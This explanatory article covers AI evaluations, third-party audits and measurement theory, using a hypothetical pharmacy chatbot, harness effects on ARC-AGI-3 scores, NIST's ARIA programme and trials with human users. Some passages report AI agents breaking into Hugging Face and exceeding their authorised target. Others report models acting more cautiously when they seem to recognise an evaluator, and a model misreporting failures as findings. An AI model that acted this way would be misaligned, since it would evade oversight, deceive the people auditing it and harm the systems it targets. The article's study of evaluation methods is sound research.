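# Putting AI evaluations in context for third-party audits, and the measurement theories proposed to unify them

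## Evaluations, audits and measurement: the background

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, or studies of how well people do a task with the system's help. Most evaluations produce a numerical score, and developers publish such scores when they release a model. Outsiders then have to decide what they can conclude from those scores about a system in use.

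In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chain bought access to a language model from a developer, wrote instructions for the model, connected it to the chain's product information and added a filter for risky requests. The developer has published the model's high score on a benchmark of medical exam questions. What can anyone conclude from that score about how often the assistant gives customers bad advice on combining two painkillers?

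Without further evidence, the benchmark result reveals little about how well the model will serve the chain's customers. Exam questions are neatly worded, but customers misspell drug names and forget to mention that they are pregnant. The developer also tested the model without the instructions, data and filter that the chain adds. A system's deployment context consists of the users, tasks, tools, safeguards and surroundings in which people use it, and the benchmark included almost none of the chain's. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) complain more generally that organisations often assess AI systems with static benchmarks, internal demos or short tests that reveal little about real-world performance.

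The score may still be good evidence of something. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, reduces the outsider's job to asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. In the pharmacy case, the claim is about advice to customers, but the test used exam questions, and nobody has provided evidence connecting the two.

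### Evaluations, audits and who does them

An audit is a formal, systematic assessment by an organisation, and it draws on one or more evaluations. Writers use different terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses "audit" for the formalised process and "evaluation" for the benchmark, red-teaming exercise or user study it draws on. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction but calls the broader process an "assessment", meaning a judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. That evidence may include documents, interviews and a review of processes as well as test results. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest definition, in which auditing is a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about the actions or properties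 of an AI system, an organisation or a process, and communicating the result to the people it concerns.

So an auditor of the pharmacy assistant might run a benchmark. The auditor might also read the complaints log, interview the pharmacist who wrote the instructions, and check whether anyone responds when the filter blocks a message, because even a carefully produced benchmark score doesn't provide this information.

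A third-party auditor is an assessor that is neither the developer of the system nor its customer. In the pharmacy case, this excludes the developer's safety team and the chain's IT department. Mökander and colleagues compare such external audits with internal ones, which a department of the company carries out and reports to the board. Internal auditors see more, but they run a higher risk of colluding with the people they check, and managers can ignore recommendations that threaten the business. Mökander and colleagues conclude that language models need external audits because these incentives are worst where capabilities rise quickly and competition is strong, as is the case for language models. OpenAI, itself a developer, similarly says that outside assessors protect a company against confirming what it already believes.

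The drawback of external evaluation is that outsiders see less than the developer does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A "third-party" audit may also be less independent than the term suggests. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions, but in other cases the developer commissions the audit from a professional services firm, which makes the developer that firm's client.

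### Auditing a company, a model or an application

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing at three levels, and the pharmacy case has something to look at on each.

A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation. The auditors review its procedures and quality management, compile a record of how the model was developed, and identify who is responsible for what. They need privileged access to documents, facilities and staff. Their full report goes to the company's management and usually stays private.

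A model audit examines a language model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular product. Mökander and colleagues suggest at least four characteristics to test: performance on various tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, how hard it is to extract training data, and truthfulness.

An application audit examines the finished product, here the assistant on the pharmacy's website. The auditors ask whether its intended function is legal and ethically acceptable, and they keep monitoring its effects after launch because a check beforehand cannot catch them all.

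Mökander and colleagues call the choice between auditing the model and auditing the application a false dichotomy. Customers get hurt at the application, but some problems start upstream, for instance in where the training data came from, and a pharmacy chain can neither see nor fix those. Auditing the model is difficult, though, because auditors have to test it for uses that nobody has specified yet. The best approach Mökander and colleagues can offer is to try the model on many possible uses and weigh the results together. They use the benchmark TruthfulQA to show how far this falls short. It has 817 questions across 38 domains, including healthcare, and produces a percentage for how truthful a model is. They warn that even a strong result does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised domain, which would include pharmacy.

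Readers who see "independently audited" should therefore find out what the auditors examined. Even if a developer has excellent procedures and a robust model, the pharmacy's instructions can cause the assistant to recommend the house brand to people who should not take it. Mökander and colleagues expect audits to provide effective assurance only when auditors coordinate all three kinds, so that limits found in the model inform the audit of the application, and problems in the application are reported to the developer.

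### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do when someone pushes it to do its best, while its propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. The pharmacy's assistant might pass a capability test by identifying a dangerous drug interaction every time a tester asks about it directly, yet fail to mention the danger when a customer asks only which of two painkillers is cheaper.

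The two properties need different tests. For capability, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible setup, with the tools, effort and supporting software that a capable user would reasonably use. If testers accidentally hold the system back, their score does not measure the capability they claim it does. Failure is also weaker evidence than success, because one genuine success shows that the system can do the task, while repeated failures may only show that the testers did not try hard enough.

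Trying hard to elicit a behavior is the wrong way to measure a system's propensity for it. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a team that wants to know how often a conversational search engine produces stereotypes in typical use. If the team samples from red-teaming sessions, where people were trying to provoke stereotypes, it will vastly overestimate the rate.

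There is also less guidance on evaluating propensity. OpenAI's playbook sets aside how third parties should do it, and adds that researchers still need to work out how the software around a model affects propensity tests. This gap is a problem for the pharmacy chain, because most of what it wants to know about its assistant concerns propensity.

### Validity and reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. If someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms, the scale is unreliable, because a person's weight does not change that much so quickly.

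Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A high mark on a written driving test, for example, is good evidence that the candidate knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can merge onto a motorway. Likewise, a benchmark's validity can only be judged for a specific interpretation and use of its scores.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. The written exam could give a candidate the same mark every time and still be useless as evidence of whether they can drive on a motorway. Developers who report that a benchmark score barely moves between runs have given useful evidence of reliability, but they have not shown that the benchmark measures what they say it measures.

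Reliability and validity are both harder to establish for AI. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the classical idea of reliability assumes that what is being measured stays the same, while AI systems change with new data and further training, sometimes in ways that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant does worse in May than it did in March. The test may be noisy, or the developer may have updated the model in April without telling anyone. An outsider with only the two scores cannot tell which. Validity is harder to establish because much of what people want to know about AI, such as how risky a system is, cannot be measured directly. Evaluators have to infer it from evidence such as benchmark results, usage logs and user surveys.

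### Where the measurement ideas come from

Other fields met these problems first. The physical sciences addressed them through metrology, the science of units, standards and calibration. For example, scientists agree on the length of a metre, then check rulers against it. Psychologists had a harder problem because they can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly.

One of their early contributions was a scheme for classifying measurement scales. According to Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens coined the four scale names in their title in the early 1940s. Stevens published the scheme in 1946. He proposed that the way someone assigns numbers to things limits which comparisons between those numbers make sense. The scheme came to dominate statistics in the social sciences, but statisticians objected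 to it from the start. Velleman and Wilkinson side with the objectors.

The modern idea of validity grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee, which tried between 1950 and 1954 to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) reports that the committee had to distinguish four types of validity, each of which called for a different type of research. The committee's main innovation was "construct validity", which concerns tests of things that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a thing a construct, or more plainly a concept. Anxiety is an example, because psychologists can't check a test of anxiety by comparing its scores with anxiety itself. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued for treating validity as one overall judgement about whether evidence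 and theory support the way people interpret and use a score. The definition of validity given above follows him.

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier argued that their colleagues paid too little attention to whether measurements reflected the intended concepts, and described the steps for turning a loose idea into scores for individual cases. Chouldechova and colleagues see the same neglect in AI evaluation, where a team may go straight from a vague notion like "stereotyping" to asking crowdworkers to label outputs as stereotyping or not. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists have long worked on, and that machine-learning researchers should learn from them.

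### Two kinds of proposal

Staufer and colleagues want to improve how evaluations are reported. They argue that selective or obscure reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading, and that developers have good reason to want a favourable audit. They propose the audit card, a structured statement of who audited what, how, and under which conditions.

Others want a common theory so that results from different tests can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues extend Adcock and Collier's framework beyond the definition of concepts to cover which cases evaluators test, what larger set of cases they want to describe, and what quantity they calculate. They admit that their framework offers no guidance on how to carry out a measurement or on which decisions it should inform. Perrier, who calls the current state of the field a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices",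 is more ambitious. He wants a general theory of measurement for AI that draws on metrology, psychometrics and the mathematics of scales, though so far he has only outlined it.

An auditor needs both measurement theory and guidance on reporting test conditions. Even a perfectly defined measurement is of little use to readers who cannot find out that the auditors had two days and never saw the filter. Nor does a detailed list of test conditions fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

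### Larger roles, disputed methods

These concerns were fairly academic until outside evaluators became part of the companies' own safety plans. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. To make a slowdown verifiable, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Mökander and colleagues had already said in 2023 that standards for language models had yet to emerge.

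OpenAI announced its own scheme in November, under which staff from four outside organisations become "embedded assessors". Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) find the access much narrower than the "employee-like" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist and that it hopes to help establish some. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

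Better access would not settle the argument over methods. *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures* (Huo and Inskeep, 2026) reports that some evaluators caution that the science lags behind what people are asking of it. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, makes a basic complaint about reliability in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). He says many evaluations leave out how much a model's responses to prompts vary.

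An evaluation may be less valid if a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious when the user was presented as an employee of an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," said Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. If something similar happens with the pharmacy's assistant, an auditor whose questions sound like an auditor's will get slightly more careful advice than customers do.

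## How test conditions and deployment change a result

In Transluce's tests, changing who seemed to be asking had only a small effect on average. Other conditions matter far more: in September 2026, one model scored 63% or 100% on the same puzzles, depending on the software connecting it to them.

### Prompts and scaffolds

A language model does not retain earlier messages on its own. Each time a user sends a message, other software, called a scaffold or harness, selects which instructions, documents and earlier messages to give the model. The pharmacy's scaffold includes the pharmacist's instructions and the code that resends the conversation whenever the customer sends a new message.

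The best-documented case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. Players get no rules and no stated goal, so they have to learn each game by trying things. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The score puzzled the company because the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost the record of its early moves.

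OpenAI then ran the games with the settings it uses in its own products, which keep the model's reasoning and summarise the history when it grows too long instead of cutting it off. These two changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The next flagship model showed a similar gap. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter" harness, which preserves the reasoning and summarises long histories. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra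 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The harness may even change which model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, almost nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Astra ahead, at 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

That results page also lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, without mentioning the harness. A reader would think OpenAI's models had gone from near zero to near perfect in two months. But the first score comes from the standard harness, and the second matches the score from the adapted one. On the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence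 based on the 99.9% score.

Progress over time is hard to interpret for the same reason. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by people. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, so those two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from the model.

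The ARC-AGI-3 failure could easily happen on a pharmacy's website. A customer might mention in her first message that she is pregnant, ask about hay fever and sun cream, and in her twelfth message ask for something for a headache. If the pharmacy's software keeps only the last ten messages, the model's input no longer includes the pregnancy when it answers. A benchmark of single exam questions would never reveal this problem.

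### The computing budget

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and whoever runs them can set how much they reason. More reasoning costs more per step but gives the model more room to try an idea, detect that it fails and try another.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings with each harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low setting, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at the maximum. The gains shrink at higher settings, which fits ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, where scores typically level off as thinking time increases. However, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at the low setting, so more effort doesn't always help.

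The run at maximum effort also cost less than the run at low effort, $26,098 compared with $38,166. A likely explanation is that more thinking early in the game reduced the number of moves needed, which more than offset the added cost per move. An auditor who wants to hold the budget constant therefore has to say whether that means effort per step or money per task.

Effort hardly mattered on the adapted harness, where every effort setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. On the standard harness, the difference between low and maximum effort was 45 points. An auditor who measured the effect of effort only on the standard harness would have been badly wrong about the adapted one, so auditors can't measure the effect of each condition once and then add the effects up.

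For the pharmacy, the risk is that the developer ran its exam questions at the highest setting, while the chain chose a low one to keep replies quick and cheap. The published score would then come from a setting that the chain's customers never use.

### Tools and safeguards

Tools let a model use code for work it would otherwise have to do in its own reasoning. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a more advanced harness where it could write and run code. For some games, the model built a small software library. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It also notes that the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so the results can't be compared with human performance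 in the usual way.

Safeguards usually work by stopping a system from doing something it would otherwise do. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The 48% is highly informative about the model's propensity, but it doesn't estimate how often the finished product misbehaves, because the finished product has the safeguards. The wording also leaves unclear whether GPT-6 Astra was tested without safeguards too. If it was tested with them, some of the improvement is due to the safeguards.

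OpenAI is more explicit about another comparison, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. To compare developers fairly, OpenAI used a generic harness without the automatic review and confirmation steps that its customers normally have. Astra did even better when OpenAI switched the default protections back on.

An auditor of the pharmacy assistant would want to test it with the filter off and with it on. Testing with the filter off shows how the assistant responds when a dangerous request gets past the filter, and testing with it on shows what customers get. The tests with the filter on should include harmless questions, because a filter that blocks every mention of codeine will look very safe while turning away people who have a prescription.

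### The mix of tasks

An overall score is an average, so it depends on how many questions of each kind the testers include. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gets 98% of simple questions right, such as those about opening hours and pack sizes, and 80% of questions about combining medicines. On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 89%. If only one real question in ten is about combinations, it gets 96.2% right in use (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80%). The chain could truthfully advertise the 96.2%, but a customer asking about combining two painkillers would still face a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer. An audit therefore has to define its population, meaning the full set of cases it makes a claim about.

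The mix of benchmarks also affects rankings. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

Some testers choose their mix of tasks deliberately. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. They chose to leave out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, even though they call it bad at software engineering. This selection is a reasonable way to track the frontier, but the ranking might differ for a buyer with ordinary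 office work.

Epoch tested models under conditions closer to deployment by giving them its own staff's work. In the October version, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Each score is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the model met, and 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

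In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's work and Fable scored 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task.

Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance in real work. Benchmark makers often base difficulty on what earlier AI could do, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on a particular benchmark. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those needing judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on output that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.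 This treated the effect of a test condition as a lack of ability, and OpenAI claims that ARC Prize's harness encourages people to make the same mistake.

Epoch's result covers only a handful of tasks at one organisation. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try. That makes sense for finding out what models can't yet do, but it pushes the average below the rate for everything Epoch's staff do in a week.

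### The people using the system

Benchmarks leave out the user, who may ask the wrong question, misread the reply or give up halfway even when the model can produce the right answer. Tests of how well people do with AI help are rarer and take longer, and they can show much lower performance.

The clearest case is in biology, where the best models outperform experts on benchmarks of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge, which has raised fears that they could help beginners acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Chance decided who got the AI's help, so the two groups should have been alike on average in everything else, and a difference in their results would be evidence of the AI's effect. The researchers registered their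 design in advance, used independent adjudicators and fixed their statistical plan before learning who had been in which group. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

This trial was a big step forward from earlier hands-on studies, which had ten participants or fewer or covered only short tasks. It shows that models with expert-level benchmark scores can give beginners little measurable benefit in the lab. Benchmarks don't measure whether novices can get expert knowledge out of a model or apply it over long and complicated work. The trial doesn't prove that the help was useless, because a trial of this size can miss a modest effect by chance. The models also date from mid-2025 and are now old.

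The pharmacy chain could run such a trial on its website by showing the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the visitors who agree to take part, and the old search page to the other half. A pharmacist who doesn't know which version each visitor saw would then judge whether that person ended up with a suitable medicine. This would tell the chain what it wants to know, which is whether the assistant makes people's choices better or worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the popular term for these experiments, "uplift studies", wrongly implies that the effect must be an improvement.

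The same guidelines list several ways a trial of AI can go wrong even with proper randomisation. Participants in the comparison group may use a chatbot on their phones, and those in the AI group may ignore the AI. The developer may update the model halfway through, so the second half of the trial tests a different system. Remedies include monitoring what participants do and keeping the same model version throughout. The guidelines also set a stricter statistical threshold than usual, 0.005, for new claims about cause and effect.

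Even a flawless trial gives the chain evidence only about the model, task and group of people it tested, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against reading more into a single study. Whether the result carries over to other settings is a question of external validity. A trial with university students would be a poor guide to the pharmacy's customers in their eighties who take six medicines.

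A further condition, which Transluce's experiment touched on, is whether the model recognises a test.

### NIST's attempt to combine several kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several of these conditions in one evaluation. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes the programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, as an environment that simulates deployment contexts. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

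Applications attempted one or more of three tasks. In TV Spoilers, they had to discuss a series without revealing the plot, as a harmless stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Meal Planner required recipes that fit a user's diet, and represented the risks of personalised advice. Pathfinder involved planning a trip, and represented AI's tendency to state falsehoods confidently.

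NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent a fixed script of prompts. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts, including a request for July 4th hamburgers for someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. NIST counted both releasing forbidden information and withholding permitted information as violations, so an application couldn't pass by refusing everything (NIST, 2025). In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

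Seven annotators then labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. In 111 of 964 risk assessments, the annotators could not tell whether the application had broken a rule.

NIST's Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) scores AI systems on a scale that runs up to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to maintain its functionality across a variety of real-world contexts and user expectations. The index is a measurement tree, with individual answers at the bottom and each higher point summarising the points beneath it. *Branching Out* (2025) formally defines such trees and uses CoRIx as its example.

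In one of NIST's published examples, a meal planner's field-testing score is 2.80, the average of 3.56 from the annotators' labels and 2.03 from the testers' own perceptions. The overall score, at the top of the tree, is the highest of the three testing scores.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
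| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of testing. Anyone who had relied on the fixed script would have thought application A almost free of risk and application C alarming. The meal planner scored worse with the script than in red teaming, even though red teamers were trying to break it. One possible reason is that the script's eight prompts were full of traps, such as nut allergies and a wish for raw food, while field testers asked for whatever they felt like eating. Part of the gap could come from the measures, since the three kinds of testing did not use identical sets of questions. But the gap also appears on the first risk question, which annotators answered for all three. On that question, the meal planner scored 9.00 with the script, 3.15 in red teaming and 1.88 in the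 field.

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each example involves a different application and task. So readers can't use the table to tell whether the travel planner is safer than the meal planner.

Field testers saw less risk in the meal planner than the annotators did (2.03 against 3.56), and more in the TV application (5.00 against 3.58). Like the field testers, pharmacy customers would probably often be unable to spot a mistake in the advice, so a chain that relied on satisfaction surveys could miss errors that a pharmacist would catch at once.

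Taking the highest score as the overall result is cautious because a good result in one setting cannot cancel a bad one in another. However, the overall 6.30 doesn't show how well the meal planner did with ordinary users. Evaluators will need to look more closely to see that, and a NIST official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* presents the tree as a way to do so.

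In the pilot, NIST decided which questions should count towards which concept only after testing, and it wants to build that step into the design in future. It is considering giving some indicators more weight than others. It is still working on a wider range of contexts, a way to carry measurement uncertainty up the tree, and the mathematics for comparing trees statistically. Without the last two, nobody can tell whether a difference between 2.88 and 2.36 is statistically meaningful.

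NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations of an application. The manual may be more useful to an auditor than the index.

### Comparable results or relevant ones

Testers comparing models have a good reason to hold everything else the same. Epoch AI, for instance, uses each model's default setting for randomness and an empty system prompt (no standing instructions), which keeps one developer from winning through clever prompting. But hardly anyone sells a product set up this way. The pharmacy's assistant has pages of standing instructions, and the chain is paying for the effect they have on the model's answers.

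ARC Prize and OpenAI argued over whether to test all models under the same conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that its standardised approach ensures fair comparisons. OpenAI wants people to compare models using the settings it deploys. OpenAI benefits from this, but identical conditions can indeed be unfair, because a harness that discards reasoning handicaps a model much more if the model was trained to rely on that reasoning.

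ARC Prize has since decided to report both scores and label them. It says the standard harness is for comparing models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one is for measuring how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. This seems right, though the adapted score represents deployment only for users with a similar setup. ChatGPT's settings are realistic for ChatGPT, but the pharmacy chain wrote its own software, so a score from OpenAI's harness may be as far from what the chain's customers experience as a score from ARC Prize's.

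Running the standard test and then correcting the score for local conditions doesn't work, because the correction for one condition can depend on another. In the reasoning effort results, the correction was large on one harness and small on the other. Testing every combination isn't feasible either. Six conditions with two settings each make 64 combinations, and ARC Prize's 12 runs of a single model on a single benchmark cost about $358,000.

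The auditor's choice of test conditions depends on the claim. If the chain is deciding which of two developers' models to buy, or wants to check a developer's published score, standard conditions are enough. For a claim about the advice customers get, the auditor has to test the assistant as the chain runs it, with its instructions, product data, filter and usual effort setting. An audit that covers both claims can run the same questions through both setups. The difference in results would show how much the chain's additions help or harm, and the chain can change those additions even though it can't change the model. If the budget allows only one setup, it should be the one on the website, because only that one can give customers bad advice.

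## Stating what the audit is to measure

The pharmacy chain claims that its assistant gives unsafe dosing advice in response to under 1% of typical questions. An auditor can't check this yet, even by testing the assistant exactly as it runs on the website, because the chain hasn't said whether an answer is unsafe if it gives the right dose but leaves out a warning, or whether typical questions are the ones shoppers ask or the ones patients ask in a clinic. Two competent auditors could settle these points differently and test the same assistant, and one could report a rate several times the other's without either making a mistake.

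### From a vague idea to a number

Wallach and colleagues divide measurement into four levels, following Adcock and Collier. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term such as "unsafe advice". The systematised concept is an explicit definition that keeps some of those meanings, drops others and links the ones it keeps to things people can observe. The measurement instrument is whatever turns observations into scores, such as guidelines for annotators, a classifier or a rule for adding up labels, and the measurements are those scores. Systematisation is getting from the background concept to the definition, operationalisation is building an instrument from the definition, and application is using the instrument on actual cases.

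Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might first choose which groups to consider, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition that mentions dehumanising or offensive associations. That definition is still too loose for counting, so the team searches the research literature for specific patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The indicator for each pattern is the number of times it occurs in one of the system's outputs, and the team adds the indicators together. The team waits until this point to decide whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will do the counting, and to write guidelines for them.

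Writing the definition before building a classifier gives people who can't follow the classifier's code something they can dispute. Wallach and colleagues imagine members of the chosen groups pointing out that the list omits calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

Keeping the levels apart also makes it easier to locate a fault. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, what a culturally appropriate picture of certain objects would look like. They turned the answers into a checklist for each object. A human annotator and the model GPT-4o then applied the checklist for a Keralan racing boat to 50 AI-generated images. The human accepted none, while GPT-4o accepted 17%. Since both used the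 same definition, the disagreement had to come from how they applied it, and GPT-4o turned out to be poor at judging the shape of the boat's stern.

For the pharmacy, the auditor can borrow from research on doctors' mistakes. Dean and colleagues defined a prescribing error through a Delphi study, in which experts give and revise their judgements over several rounds. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* reports that, under this definition, an error occurs when a decision about a prescription, or the writing of it, unintentionally makes timely and effective treatment significantly less likely or raises the risk of harm, compared with generally accepted practice. The definition excludes some things a hospital might dislike, such as prescribing a medicine it doesn't stock. *Prevalence and types of prescribing errors made by non-medical prescribers* reports that Dean and colleagues also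 listed situations that count as errors and situations that may count, depending on the patient.

Even with a careful definition, an instrument can miss some of what it is meant to measure. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* describes a study that used Dean's definition but looked for errors only among the computer alerts set aside for a pharmacist to check. A mistake that triggered no alert could therefore meet the definition without being counted.

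An auditor might define unsafe dosing advice as an answer that would lead a customer who followed it to take more than is safe for someone in their situation, or too little for a treatment they need to be effective. The situation includes everything the customer has told the assistant. The indicators could be a single dose that is too high or too low, too short a gap between doses, the same ingredient in two products, and a dose that is wrong for the customer's age or for pregnancy. Any one of these makes an answer unsafe. A refusal to answer is unhelpful but doesn't count as unsafe.

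The list will probably need additions. *Defining electronic-prescribing and infusion-related medication errors in paediatric intensive care* found that new hospital technology had introduced errors that didn't fit the older lists. A chat assistant could also introduce new errors, such as giving the correct dose of the wrong product after a customer has asked about two.

### Skipping the definition

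When evaluators go straight from the background concept to an instrument, nobody knows exactly what they have measured. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping that start with high-level definitions and then rely on crowdworkers. The definitions leave so much open that the crowdworkers have to use their own ideas of what a stereotype is. Some may think that a true generalisation about a group can't be a stereotype, while others think it can, so the resulting score mixes these views in unknown proportions.

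Capabilities also need to be defined. The benchmark MATH treats mathematical reasoning as problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath is about what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A good score on either could be advertised as "strong mathematical reasoning". Even something as mechanical as a model repeating its training data needs a definition, which has to specify whether 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row are enough or 50 are needed, and whether a translation counts. The same model will get a different rate under each choice, which matters a great deal in a copyright dispute.

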